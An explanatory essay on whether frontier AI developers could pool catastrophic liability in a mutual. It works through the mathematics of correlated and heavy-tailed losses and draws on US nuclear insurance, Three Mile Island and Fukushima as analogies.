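# Correlated failure among frontier AI developers and the limits of mutual liability pools

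## What is a mutual liability pool for frontier AI developers?

In a mutual liability pool, companies with similar risks insure one another against lawsuits through an insurer they jointly own or fund. Shipowners have run such pools since 1855, and US nuclear operators share part of the cost of any serious reactor accident under the federal Price-Anderson Act. Frontier AI developers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. In the past few years, several writers on law and insurance have proposed that these developers do something similar for catastrophes their models cause.

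Whether such a pool would work depends largely on how often its members would fail at the same time. Shipowners can jointly pay for a sunken tanker because nearly all their other ships are still afloat. Frontier developers share suppliers, data sources and training methods, so it is less clear that most would be unharmed when one fails.

### How liability insurance and pooling work

Liability insurance covers what a company owes to other people when its products or actions hurt them. The company pays a premium in advance, and the insurer pays legal costs and damages up to a policy limit, which usually applies to the total for the year. The company pays anything above the limit itself. Insurers buy their own coverage from reinsurers so that one enormous claim does not bankrupt them.

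A mutual insurer belongs to its policyholders, who make up the shortfall in a bad year, whereas an ordinary insurer belongs to shareholders, who put up the capital and keep the profit. Some mutuals collect most of their money up front. Others rely on retrospective premiums, which members owe only after a loss. Members like these because they can keep the money in their own businesses until it is needed, but the pool's ability to cover a loss then depends on whether its members can pay when the loss occurs.

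Suppose five firms can each pay up to $4 billion in damages, and a court orders one of them to pay $10 billion. Alone, that firm pays $4 billion and goes bankrupt, leaving its victims $6 billion short. If the five have agreed to split any such loss equally, each pays $2 billion, the victims are paid in full, and no firm goes bankrupt. The total loss is the same, but each firm has swapped a small chance of owing $10 billion for a roughly five times larger chance of owing $2 billion, which it can survive. Each member's costs therefore vary less, an effect insurers call diversification.

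Real pools divide claims into layers by size. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) describes how shipowners do this. Twelve clubs, which together cover more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage, each pay smaller claims alone and share claims above $10 million. They jointly buy reinsurance of up to $3.1 billion for a single claim and have agreed to contribute again beyond that, up to a ceiling of about $9 billion.

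### Why developers might need one

A firm is "judgment-proof" when it owes more in damages than it can pay. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, argues that no frontier developer is likely to have the money for a bad enough catastrophe. For scale, he cites Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That is less than 1% of the pandemic's cost. It would have been just enough to cover Katrina's damage if the company had not also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power.

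Friedman worries about incentives as well as compensation. A firm that can lose at most what it owns has no financial reason to guard against damage beyond that amount.

Commercial insurance closes little of this gap. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had been unable to buy enough insurance to cover its possible litigation costs, and EconoFact notes that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of its $1.5 billion settlement of a copyright dispute over books. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan 2026) quotes the company telling prospective investors that no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole industry, may have the capacity to cover a catastrophe.

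Insurers hesitate mainly because they have almost no record of past losses to price from, and the technology changes faster than a record could build up. Semafor compared this to cyber insurance in the 2010s, when insurers without historical data suffered massive losses before they raised premiums and narrowed their cover. Some insurers are already narrowing their cover for AI. According to Afroze, the American insurer W. R. Berkley introduced an "absolute" exclusion of AI claims for several kinds of business policy, and AIG and Great American soon followed.

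The most detailed estimate of the losses private insurers could bear is in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026). They think catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain the private market without exceeding its capacity. They class losses above $50 billion as "societal-scale" and consider them almost uninsurable by conventional means.

### A mutual for model developers

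Cristian Trout has done the most to make the case for a mutual among frontier developers, starting from the example of the nuclear industry. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) argued that the law should hold developers alone liable for AI catastrophes, whether or not anyone could prove them careless, and cap that liability well above what they could pay on their own. Developers would have to carry insurance. He suggested a mutual only as one way to stop a monopoly insurer from abusing its position.

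A year later, Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, favoured a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, that would cover a few major developers for the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies leave out. He did not expect it to form by itself. Lawmakers would have to require the cover and bar "pure captives", which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company and so do not transfer its risk to anyone else.

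Trout says in that article that he is setting aside the spreading of risk, the usual purpose of insurance, to ask whether an insurer with its own money at stake would make developers more careful. So the leading argument for an AI mutual is mostly about supervision, and one can accept it while doubting that the members' risks would diversify at all.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* places the mutual in what insurers call a coverage tower, a stack of layers that each pay only after losses exceed the top of the layer below.

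- Ordinary insurers and reinsurers would take the first losses.
- The mutual would add capacity that they cannot supply. Catastrophe bonds could add more; their buyers earn high interest but lose their money if a defined disaster happens.
- The government would absorb what is left, through a backstop, meaning a promise to pay losses above what private parties can bear.

Trout and colleagues say the proportions in their drawing of the tower are illustrative and leave a full treatment to a later paper, so the size of the mutual's layer is an open question. They do say clearly that commercial insurers should not be expected to provide most of the money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) would instead rely on the bonds to cover what traditional insurance cannot.

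Dattani, Trout and Kvist (2026) make the most recent case for a mutual in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*. They think courts are too slow and too poorly equipped to govern frontier AI. Most lawsuits end in a settlement drafted by lawyers, and no expert ever works out what went wrong. They argue that a mutual with the developers' own money at risk would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool safety research.

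Afroze would instead set up separate pools for finance, health care and human resources, and would require both the vendors of AI systems and the larger organisations that use them to join. These pools would have many more members than a pool of frontier developers, but the extra members might help less than expected. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. A defect at one of the three could therefore bring claims from thousands of policyholders at once, which insurers call accumulation risk.

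### Friedman's shared residual liability

Friedman's scheme starts from a legal duty, unlike the others, which start from an insurance policy. If a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay all the damages, every other frontier developer must help pay the rest. He models this on state guaranty associations, through which American insurers pay an insolvent insurer's claims.

In the five-firm example, the firm at fault would first pay its whole $4 billion. The other four would divide the remaining $6 billion, paying $1.5 billion each if they were equally risky. If they were not, the riskier firms would pay more, under a formula that might include computing power, the size of a firm's models and its revenue from AI. The victims would receive as much as under the equal split, but the firm at fault would be ruined.

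Friedman counts that as an advantage because it limits moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the cost. He also sees a difficulty, since a bankrupt developer might have been close to a breakthrough in safety, or its staff and assets might pass to a less scrupulous rival. He therefore allows for other triggers, such as a fixed sum of damages or a public authority's decision, and suggests that the firm at fault could receive its rivals' money as a loan to repay over time.

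A mutual could follow from this scheme. Companies that knew they might have to pay for a rival's disaster would want insurance against it, and might provide it for one another. It is fairly well established that rivals can do this. Friedman notes in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* that many of the largest US law firms run mutuals together even though they compete hard for clients.

### Who is proposing this, and does such a pool exist?

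Several of these authors have a commercial interest in the subject. Trout, Kvist and Dattani work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that, as Trout wrote in January 2026, competes to help insurers price AI risk and to provide AI cover. The company would plausibly gain from any rule that required developers to carry insurance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also lists staff of the insurer QBE and the broker Aon among its authors, along with academics and one employee each of Anthropic and OpenAI, though a note in the paper says that being listed does not mean endorsing every claim. These interests do not make the arguments wrong. Trout made the first of them before he joined the company, and other organisations paid for his 2025 research. Friedman, who reached a similar conclusion by a different route, was a law student.

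As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have founded a mutual pool for frontier developers, though a few related efforts could be mistaken for one. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan a joint body for safety standards and hope to launch it by early 2027. A standards body can tell its members how to test a model, but it does not pay their damages. In the autumn of 2026, the White House and several leading AI companies released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes as a voluntary path towards self-regulation. *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth* (Naik, 2026) reports that captive insurance is growing fast around AI data centres, but that insurance covers physical damage to property.

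### Losses that are too large and losses that come together

The first criterion for an insurable risk in Trout and colleagues' glossary is many independent and identically distributed exposure units, meaning many separate risks of the same kind whose losses don't tend to occur together. A pool of frontier developers would have only a handful of members (the authors grant that there are "inherently few customers"), and their independence is in doubt. If one flaw in several companies' models leads to claims against all of them, the pool must bill firms that are already paying damages of their own. Collecting premiums in advance would not remove the problem, because a fund big enough for one disaster would then have to pay for several.

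The danger of correlated losses is distinct from the danger that a single catastrophe may cost too much, though the two are easy to confuse. The same glossary's definition of societal-scale risk includes both the magnitude of losses and their correlation, but its $50 billion rule of thumb measures only magnitude. The five firms, each of which can still pay at most $4 billion, show why the two need separating.

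| Event | Total damages | Victims receive without a pool | Victims receive with a pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm owes $10 billion | $10 billion | $4 billion | $10 billion |
| One firm owes $50 billion | $50 billion | $4 billion | $20 billion |
| All five firms owe $10 billion each | $50 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |

The last two rows have the same total damages and the same payout from the pool. When one firm owes $50 billion, victims receive five times what they would have received without pooling, even though the pool is exhausted. When all five firms owe $10 billion each, pooling gives victims nothing extra, because each firm pays the same $4 billion it would have paid on its own.

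Adding members helps with a single large loss but not with a flaw that every member shares. Ten more members with $4 billion each would bring the total available to $60 billion, enough to pay the single $50 billion loss in full. But if all fifteen firms had the same flaw, they would owe $150 billion and pay $60 billion, again what they would have paid separately. Correlation can also be partial. If only two of the original five had failed together, the pool could have paid both sets of victims in full, with nothing left over.

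For some range of losses, size may be the lesser obstacle for frontier developers. Anthropic's cash alone is more than twice the $50 billion at which Trout and colleagues stop relying on private insurance. A few companies that wealthy could in principle pay for a disaster that the insurance market could not, provided only one of them had caused it.

Even that proviso may be too weak. In the table, the firms not at fault still have their $4 billion when payment is due. Trout and colleagues expect that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 reactor accident that turned much of the American public against nuclear power, would hurt every frontier developer, not just the one responsible. Investors and customers might abandon the whole industry within days, and the other members would then have less money to pay claims, even though no court had found anything wrong with their models.

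## How does correlation limit what a pool can diversify?

Most groups of companies lie somewhere between failing independently and always failing together. The correlation coefficient, ρ, measures how closely two firms' losses are linked. It is 0 when the losses have no tendency to rise and fall together and 1 when they move in lockstep. A short formula uses ρ to calculate the limit on what pooling can achieve, and adding members does not raise that limit.

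### The diversification floor

Suppose a pool has N members and splits each year's total losses equally among them. Write X₁, X₂ and so on for the losses that each member causes in a year. Every member has the same expected loss and the same variance, σ², which is the average squared distance between a year's loss and the expected loss. The square root, σ, is the standard deviation. It is in dollars, so it is easier to picture: roughly, how far a typical year strays from the average. Any two members' losses have the same correlation, ρ. Each member then pays the average loss, A:

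A = (X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N) / N

The variance of a sum equals all the separate variances added together, plus one covariance for every ordered pair of members. Here there are N variances of σ² each, and N(N − 1) ordered pairs with a covariance of ρσ² each. Dividing a sum by N divides its variance by N², so:

Var(A) = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²[(1 − ρ)/N + ρ]

The whole benefit of diversification comes from the term (1 − ρ)/N, which shrinks as members join. The other term, ρ, does not depend on N, so it sets a diversification floor. However large the pool becomes, the variance of each member's bill cannot fall below ρσ², and its standard deviation cannot fall below σ√ρ.

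Because the floor depends on the square root of the correlation, even a small correlation leaves it higher than most people would guess. A correlation of 0.1 leaves each member of an infinitely large pool with 32% of the variability it had alone, and a correlation of 0.01 leaves 10%.

Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, describes the floor as classical portfolio theory. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, apply it to AI trading agents and define ρ as the average correlation across all pairs, so the pairs need not be equally correlated. Unequal size is a bigger complication. If one member's losses are much larger than the others', the pool's total losses mostly follow that member's, and adding small firms does little to stabilize them.

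How much the floor matters in practice depends on the size of the pool. With five members, the floor exceeds the diversifiable term once ρ passes 1/6. Below that, having few members adds more to the pool's variance than the correlation between them does. A correlation of 0.01 would raise the standard deviation of a five-member pool by only 2%, but it would more than triple that of a thousand-member pool. *The Unholy Trinity* (Kousky and Cooke, 2009) calls such small dependencies micro-correlations and ranks them among the main difficulties of catastrophe insurance. They matter for the large industry pools that Afroze proposes, but a pool of frontier developers would be affected mainly by larger correlations.

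### Five firms and a common shock

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates for any real company. Each of five firms has a 1% chance each year of causing a $20 billion loss, and otherwise causes none. Each firm's annual loss has an expected value of $200 million and a standard deviation of $20 billion × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about $1.99 billion.

If the firms fail independently, all five fail in the same year with probability 0.01⁵, or about once in 10 billion years. Pooling then reduces the standard deviation of each member's yearly cost by a factor of √5, to $0.89 billion.

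Now suppose that half of each firm's risk comes from a common shock, meaning one event or flaw that causes losses at every member. The shock has a 0.5% chance of occurring each year. Each firm also has a separate 0.5025% chance of failing, which keeps its total risk at exactly 1%. A firm looking only at its own risk would notice no difference, but all five now fail together about once in 200 years, 50 million times as often as before.

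The correlation follows from the chance that any two firms fail in the same year. That chance is now 0.5025%, almost all of it from the shock, compared with 0.01% for independent firms. Dividing the difference by the variance of a single yes-or-no failure (0.01 × 0.99) gives a ρ of 0.4975. Using this ρ in the formula gives the last column below.

| Members | Standard deviation of each member's yearly cost, independent firms | Same, with half of each firm's risk shared |
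|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.99 billion | $1.99 billion |
| 2 | $1.41 billion | $1.72 billion |
| 5 | $0.89 billion | $1.54 billion |
| 10 | $0.63 billion | $1.47 billion |
| 100 | $0.20 billion | $1.41 billion |
| No limit | $0 | $1.40 billion |

Pooling reduces variability by 55% for five independent firms, but by only 23% for five firms exposed to a common shock. Adding unlimited members to the correlated pool would lower its standard deviation by only another $0.14 billion, making it about as effective as a pool of two independent firms.

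Standard deviations do not measure the chance of bankruptcy, so suppose again that each firm can pay at most $4 billion. Alone, each has a 1% chance of ruin every year. Together they can just cover one $20 billion loss, so they run out of money only if two or more firms have such a loss in the same year. That happens about once in 1,020 years if their risks are independent and about once in 190 years if half their risk is shared. Pooling therefore cuts each firm's chance of ruin roughly tenfold in the independent case and roughly in half in the correlated case, where nearly all the remaining risk comes from the common shock.

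Existing catastrophe pools mostly limit correlation by choosing their members carefully, but a pool of frontier developers has far less choice. Nguyen, Wirjanto and Yang (2025), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Optimal Diversification in Catastrophe Risk Pooling*, observe that catastrophe pools usually combine distant regions or different perils so that one disaster does not hit every member. They therefore use independent losses as their benchmark, and find in US flood insurance data that their results hold under weak dependence. They do not consider strongly dependent losses.

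### The same correlation can hide different disasters

In the common-shock example, a correlation near 0.5 went with a 0.5% chance that all five firms fail together, but the same correlation can go with a different chance of joint failure, even if each firm's own chance of failure stays the same. Pairwise correlations and individual chances of failure determine the chance that all firms fail only when there are two firms with yes-or-no losses. Josef Chen proves that pools of AI models answering the same question can have identical individual error rates and identical pairwise correlations but still differ in how often every model is wrong.

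For example, a second set of five firms has a 0.84% chance each year that exactly four fail together, with each firm equally likely to be the one that survives, and a 1.65% chance that exactly one fails. In all other years, no firm fails.

| | Common shock | One firm always escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given firm fails in a year | 1% | 1% |
| Correlation between any two firms | 0.4975 | 0.4975 |
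| Standard deviation of each member's pooled cost | $1.54 billion | $1.54 billion |
| Chance that exactly four fail | Almost zero | 0.84% |
| Chance that all five fail | 0.5% | Zero |

The variance formula gives the same result for both worlds because it uses only pairs of members, but the difference would matter to a pool's managers. With the common shock, they face a $100 billion bill about once in 200 years, and no member is unharmed. In the other world, the bill never exceeds $80 billion, but a bill of that size arrives about once in 120 years. One solvent member is always left to pay a retrospective premium, though its $4 billion would cover little of the bill.

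Correlation has a further weakness when losses vary in size. Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann (2010), in *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management*, explain that it is a natural measure for risks that follow the bell-shaped normal distribution and related "elliptical" distributions. Catastrophic liability is far from bell-shaped, because it is close to zero in almost every year and enormous in a few. Correlation reduces how losses move together to a single average, which can miss what happens in those few years.

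Tail dependence is the tendency of extreme losses to occur together. To measure it between two firms, take the years in which one firm has a loss so bad that it expects to see one only every hundred years, and ask how often the other firm has an equally rare loss in the same year. Then repeat the question for losses that each firm expects once in a thousand years, once in ten thousand, and so on. In symbols, with X and Y for the two firms' losses, the coefficient of tail dependence is

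λ = the limit, as p approaches 1, of P(Y is above its p-quantile, given that X is above its p-quantile)

where the p-quantile is the level that a loss stays below with probability p. If λ is 0, the most extreme losses are effectively independent, whatever happens in milder years.

A Gaussian copula is a standard model that links two firms' losses in the way a normal distribution would, but lets each firm's losses follow any distribution. If the model's correlation is 0.5 and one firm has a once-in-20-years loss, the other has a 24% chance of having one too. That chance is 13% for once-in-a-century losses and 5% for once-in-a-millennium losses, and it keeps falling toward zero as losses get rarer. If a shared cause instead accounts for half the chance of a bad loss at every level of severity, the chance that the second firm has one too stays close to 50%, however rare the loss.

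An insurer that fitted the Gaussian model to ordinary years could therefore conclude that catastrophes are nearly independent when half of them strike everyone. More data from ordinary years would not correct the mistake, because those years contain almost no information about λ. In Josef Chen's tests of 67 AI models on mathematics problems, a Gaussian copula predicted fewer than half of the joint failures that occurred. A mutual of developers would probably do better to look for the shared causes directly, and ask how likely each is and whom it would hit, than to estimate a correlation and hope that it holds in the worst years.

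### When pooling independent losses makes things worse

In the examples so far, every failure costs $20 billion. Real catastrophes vary widely in size, and for some kinds the variation is so extreme that pooling can leave members worse off even when their losses are independent.

Statisticians describe such losses with a power law, under which the chance of a loss larger than x is roughly

P(X > x) ≈ c / x^α

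where c is a constant that sets the scale and α is the tail index. A smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is 2, losses twice as large are four times as rare. If α is 1, they are only twice as rare. When α is 2 or less, the variance is infinite, and the formula for the diversification floor no longer applies because σ² has no finite value. When α is 1 or less, even the expected loss is infinite. The average of past losses then never settles down. It keeps climbing as the record grows longer, because sooner or later a new loss outweighs everything before it.

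*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) collects estimates of α from many fields. They are 0.6 to 0.7 for nuclear accidents and cyber losses, about 0.7 for some windstorm losses, and 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquakes. Nobody can estimate α for AI catastrophes without a record of them. Cyber losses may be the closest comparison, though this is a guess.

In a simple example of a heavy tail, each of the five firms has a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe that costs at least $4 billion, and the sizes follow a power law above that minimum. Each firm can still pay only $4 billion, so alone it has a 1% yearly chance of ruin. The firms then agree to split every loss equally and without limit. Each member is now exposed to all five firms' catastrophes, but a single catastrophe can ruin it only by exceeding $20 billion, five times the old threshold. Whether pooling lowers a member's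 chance of ruin depends on how much rarer the larger catastrophes are.

| Tail index α | How many times rarer a loss five times as large is | Yearly chance of ruin alone | Yearly chance of ruin in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 1% | 0.2% |
| 1.5 | 11 | 1% | 0.45% |
| 1 | 5 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.65 | 2.8 | 1% | 1.8% |

At a tail index of 1, the two effects cancel. At 0.65, in the middle of the range for nuclear and cyber losses, pooling nearly doubles each member's probability of ruin. The agreement also causes the members to fail in the same year, although their failures were independent before they signed it.

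*Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2024) gives a stronger version of this result for independent losses from the Pareto distribution, the simplest power law, with α at or below 1. A portfolio of small shares in several such losses is more likely than one whole loss to exceed any given amount, not just very large ones. Anyone who prefers smaller losses should therefore hold a single loss, however cautious or reckless they are. In the paper's market model, firms that each start with one such loss may swap whole losses but never divide them, whereas firms whose losses have a finite mean do share them.

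Real losses are finite, since there is only so much in the world to destroy, and this is an objection to infinite-mean models. Chen and Wang accept that losses are finite, but reply that these models often fit the data better and that imposing a ceiling can give misleading results. Chen and colleagues add that much the same preference against sharing remains if losses have a high enough ceiling. That seems right, but how high the ceiling must be depends on how many members the pool has.

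### Nondiversification traps

If no catastrophe can cost more than $400 billion and the tail index stays at 0.65, a pool of five still raises each member's yearly chance of ruin from 1% to 1.8%, because the members' combined funds run out well below that limit. A pool of 20 raises it to about 2.9%. But 200 members could pay $800 billion between them, enough for two of the worst possible catastrophes in one year, and each member's chance of ruin would fall to about 0.5%. No firm would want to join a pool of five or 20, so the pool of 200 that would help them all might never form.

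*Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets* (Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, 2009) explains why insurers may rationally refuse to cover catastrophes, and may stay out of the reinsurance market, even when the industry has enough capacity to share the risk fully. This impasse, which the paper calls a nondiversification trap, can arise when the risks have heavy tails and the insurers have limited liability, meaning that they cannot lose more than they own. The paper proposes a possible role for a central agency that would bring all the insurers in at once.

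Limited liability makes joining a pool less attractive to a firm. The firm takes on part of the other members' losses, and much of what it gets in exchange is relief from damages it would not have paid anyway. In the five-firm example with a tail index of 0.65, joining the pool raises a member's expected payments from $40 million a year to about $125 million. The extra money goes to victims, which may be a good reason for a government to require a pool but gives firms no reason to start one.

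The theory fits insurers and reinsurers that are considering AI cover better than it fits the roughly five frontier developers. The developers do have limited liability, and their tail index is unknown but could plausibly be below 1. But the trap is a failure of coordination, which presupposes enough participants to escape it together. With far fewer than 200 developers, a pool would still be too small to benefit from diversification even if a central agency persuaded every one of them to join. The model also concerns insurers that can decline a risk, whereas a developer already carries the risk of its own models and decides only whether to share it. If the tail is heavy enough, splitting unlimited losses would leave the developers worse off.

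They can avoid that bargain by limiting each claim, as the shipowners' clubs do. In the model by Nguyen and colleagues, the pool likewise covers only a layer of each member's loss. Friedman's duty to pay a rival's remaining damages would need a similar limit if AI losses turned out to have a very heavy tail.

Suppose the five-firm pool pays at most $20 billion for any one member's catastrophe. A single catastrophe then costs each of the other members at most $4 billion, which they can afford. Even with a tail index of 0.65, each firm's yearly chance of ruin falls below 0.45%, compared with 1% for a firm on its own and 1.8% in the pool without a limit. Victims bear the cost, because about 35% of catastrophes would exceed $20 billion and the pool would pay nothing towards the excess.

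A limit on each claim protects the pool much less against a common shock, because the shock produces five claims at once. If half of each firm's risk is shared, the chance of ruin in the limited pool rises to about 0.7% a year. When one member goes bankrupt, the other four go bankrupt in the same year about seven times in ten.

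## How independent are nuclear accidents?

Trout and others who want a mutual for AI developers point to the US nuclear industry, whose members have promised since the 1970s to share the cost of a serious accident. Reactors seem to suit a pool well because the country has more than ninety, most stand far apart, and serious accidents are rare. But reactors share designs, suppliers and regulators, and in Japan in 2011 one tsunami led to three meltdowns within days.

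### How Price-Anderson works

When Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, insurers would offer reactor owners only $60 million of liability cover. It added a government commitment of $500 million and limited the industry's liability to the total, $560 million. In *The Price-Anderson Act*, a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) describe how a commitment from the industry later replaced the government's. From 1975, the law made the owner of each large reactor liable for up to $5 million per reactor after an accident at any other. By November 1982, when the 80th large reactor received its licence, these obligations and private insurance together came to $560 million, and the government's commitment to large reactors effectively ended.

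Congress has since raised the amounts. The current ones appear in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | Insurers of the site where the accident happens | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | All 95 participating reactors, up to about $158 million each | About $15 billion |
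| Surcharge | The same reactors, up to 5% more each | About $0.75 billion |
| Anything above that | Congress decides | No set amount |

The first three layers total about $16.3 billion, the legal limit on the industry's liability for one accident. Congress has committed to considering further relief, but the Act names no source for the money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The limit on each reactor's share also matters, because nuclear losses appear to have a tail so heavy that unlimited sharing can raise every member's chance of ruin.

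The $15 billion is a promise to pay rather than a fund, and the money would arrive slowly. eCFR's *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies* (2026), a set of federal rules, limits each reactor's payments for one accident to $24.7 million a year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. Operators must show every year that they could pay. They can post a bond or letter of credit, set aside government securities, or submit certified accounts showing that they could find the money within three months. If an operator still fails to pay, the commission can pay on its behalf, take a claim on its property and suspend its licence. These powers matter because the policy for this layer, in eCFR's *Appendix I*, covers only the premiums that insurers actually receive, plus any contingent liability of their own.

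The system also prevents one accident from triggering claims on hundreds of unrelated policies, which is the accumulation risk that insurers worry about with AI. Ordinary US property and liability policies all exclude nuclear accidents. Victims can instead claim against the reactor's operator, whose cover extends to anyone else who may be liable, such as the maker of a faulty valve.

### The operators' own mutual

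Price-Anderson covers harm to the public. Operators insure their own plants against damage through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual whose members are the operators themselves. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires at least $1.06 billion of this cover at each site so that the owner can stabilise and decontaminate a reactor after an accident. NEIL is the only insurer that provides it.

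Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) aims to be able to pay for two maximum losses, according to AM Best, which rates insurers' finances. If NEIL runs short of money, it can charge each member a retrospective premium of up to ten times its annual premium. Under a 2013 policy for the South Texas Project, NEIL charged about $3.3 million and could have demanded another $32.5 million. It has never charged a retrospective premium.

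NEIL, the industry's mutual insurer, does not treat all losses as independent. It limits its total payout for terrorist attacks on several plants, the most obvious common shock the industry faces. If terrorists damaged several plants within twelve months, NEIL would pay no more than $3.2 billion for all of them together, plus whatever it could recover from reinsurers and other sources, according to *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to the 2025 accounts of Constellation Energy, the largest US nuclear operator.

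### One failure among ninety

After an accident at one plant, customers still need the electricity from all the others. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time and sells its power at $40 a megawatt-hour earns about $315 million a year. The largest premium it could owe in a year for one accident would take about 8% of that. If the damaged reactor's owner could not pay its own share, the pool would lose only about 1% of its money. (One of the 95 participating reactors, San Onofre 1 in California, has in fact retired and earns nothing.)

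A pool of the "few major AI developers" that Trout has in mind would depend much more on each member. If a pool of five lost one developer, it would lose a fifth of its money, and the other four would each have to pay $3.75 billion to match the nuclear pool's $15 billion. Anthropic, at least, could afford that from the cash it reported in October 2026. It is harder to know whether the other four would still have healthy businesses when payment was due.

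The number of reactors exaggerates how widely the nuclear risk is spread, since many have the same owner. Constellation puts its share of the retrospective layer at about $3.5 billion, or 22%. If it could not pay, the pool would lose about as large a fraction of its money as a pool of five equal developers would if one failed to pay. But Constellation's reactors are spread across many sites, and an accident at one would normally leave it with income from the rest. Nuclear insurers have long seen the industry as small, and Arceneaux and colleagues list a "very small spread of risk" among the traditional obstacles to covering it.

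Each reactor closure also shrinks the pool by one contribution unless Congress raises the others. The United States had 110 operating reactors in 1996 and 94 in 2020.

### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

Reactor engineers have studied correlated failure for decades, mostly within single plants. A plant has several emergency generators so that it can survive the loss of one, but a flood or a repeated maintenance error could stop them all. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines such common-cause failures as multiple component failures from shared root causes.

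The simplest way to estimate the danger is the beta-factor model. Let Q be the chance that one generator fails when the plant needs it, and let β be the fraction of that chance that comes from causes shared by the whole group. The chance that all n generators fail is then approximately

P(all fail) ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]ⁿ

The first term is the chance of a shared failure, and the second is the chance that every generator fails for a separate reason. The table uses illustrative values of 1% for Q and 5% for β.

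| Generators | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if β is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 2,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2,000 |

If the generators failed independently, adding a third would cut the chance of total failure by a factor of 100. Here it cuts that chance by less than a fifth, and a fourth barely reduces it further. Adding generators cannot bring the chance of total failure below βQ, just as adding members cannot take a pool below the diversification floor. The earlier example of five firms with half their risk in common was a beta-factor model with β at 50%.

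The model doesn't allow for partial failures. It assumes that every component in the group fails when the common cause occurs, according to PTC's *Common Cause Failure Models*, a guide to reliability software. It would therefore misdescribe the pool in which one firm always escapes. The alpha-factor model instead estimates a separate probability for each number of failures. If engineers had records of 100 failure events in sets of four pumps, and 95 involved one pump, three involved two, one involved three and one involved all four, the alpha factors would be 0.95, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* that US risk assessments now mostly use this model or a similar one, Multiple Greek Letter. They describe common-cause failures as important contributors to the risk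 at nuclear plants.

Engineers can estimate these numbers because pumps and generators fail fairly often, and many plants keep records of similar equipment. There have been too few serious accidents at different companies to calculate a beta factor for them in the same way, so each accident needs to be examined separately.

### Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted. Much the same thing had happened eighteen months earlier at Davis-Besse in Ohio, another reactor made by Babcock & Wilcox. Davis-Besse was running at about 9% of full power, and its operators found the open valve in time to prevent damage. The two plants had different owners but shared weaknesses in equipment and training.

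The public's claims were small. Insurers paid about $71 million, including $29 million for expenses rather than compensation. The clean-up cost about $973 million and took about twelve years.

Other operators paid for the accident too, though not through the liability pool. Within about two months, the commission had ordered the other operating Babcock & Wilcox reactors to stay shut until their owners made changes. It issued no new operating licences for nearly a year and demanded new equipment, procedures and training across the industry. Unit 1, the undamaged reactor next door, did not restart until 1985. The requirement to carry insurance for clean-up costs dates from this period, as does the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants. Trout notes that every NEIL member must join it.

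### Fukushima

Three of the six reactors at Fukushima Dai-ichi were running on March 11, 2011, when a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut off the site's outside power. The tsunami that followed, about 45 feet high, flooded emergency generators and electrical equipment, and all three cores melted. One generator at Unit 6 kept working, which helped save Units 5 and 6. The meltdowns are a very clear example of common-cause failure among reactors on one site.

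The tsunami also reached two nuclear plants with other owners, which matters more for a pool of companies. Onagawa, to the north, stood on higher ground. At Tokai, to the south, flooding disabled one of three emergency generators, but the other two kept running. Only Tokyo Electric Power, which owned Fukushima Dai-ichi, had to compensate the public for a meltdown. If the wave had been somewhat higher at Tokai, a second company might have faced claims too.

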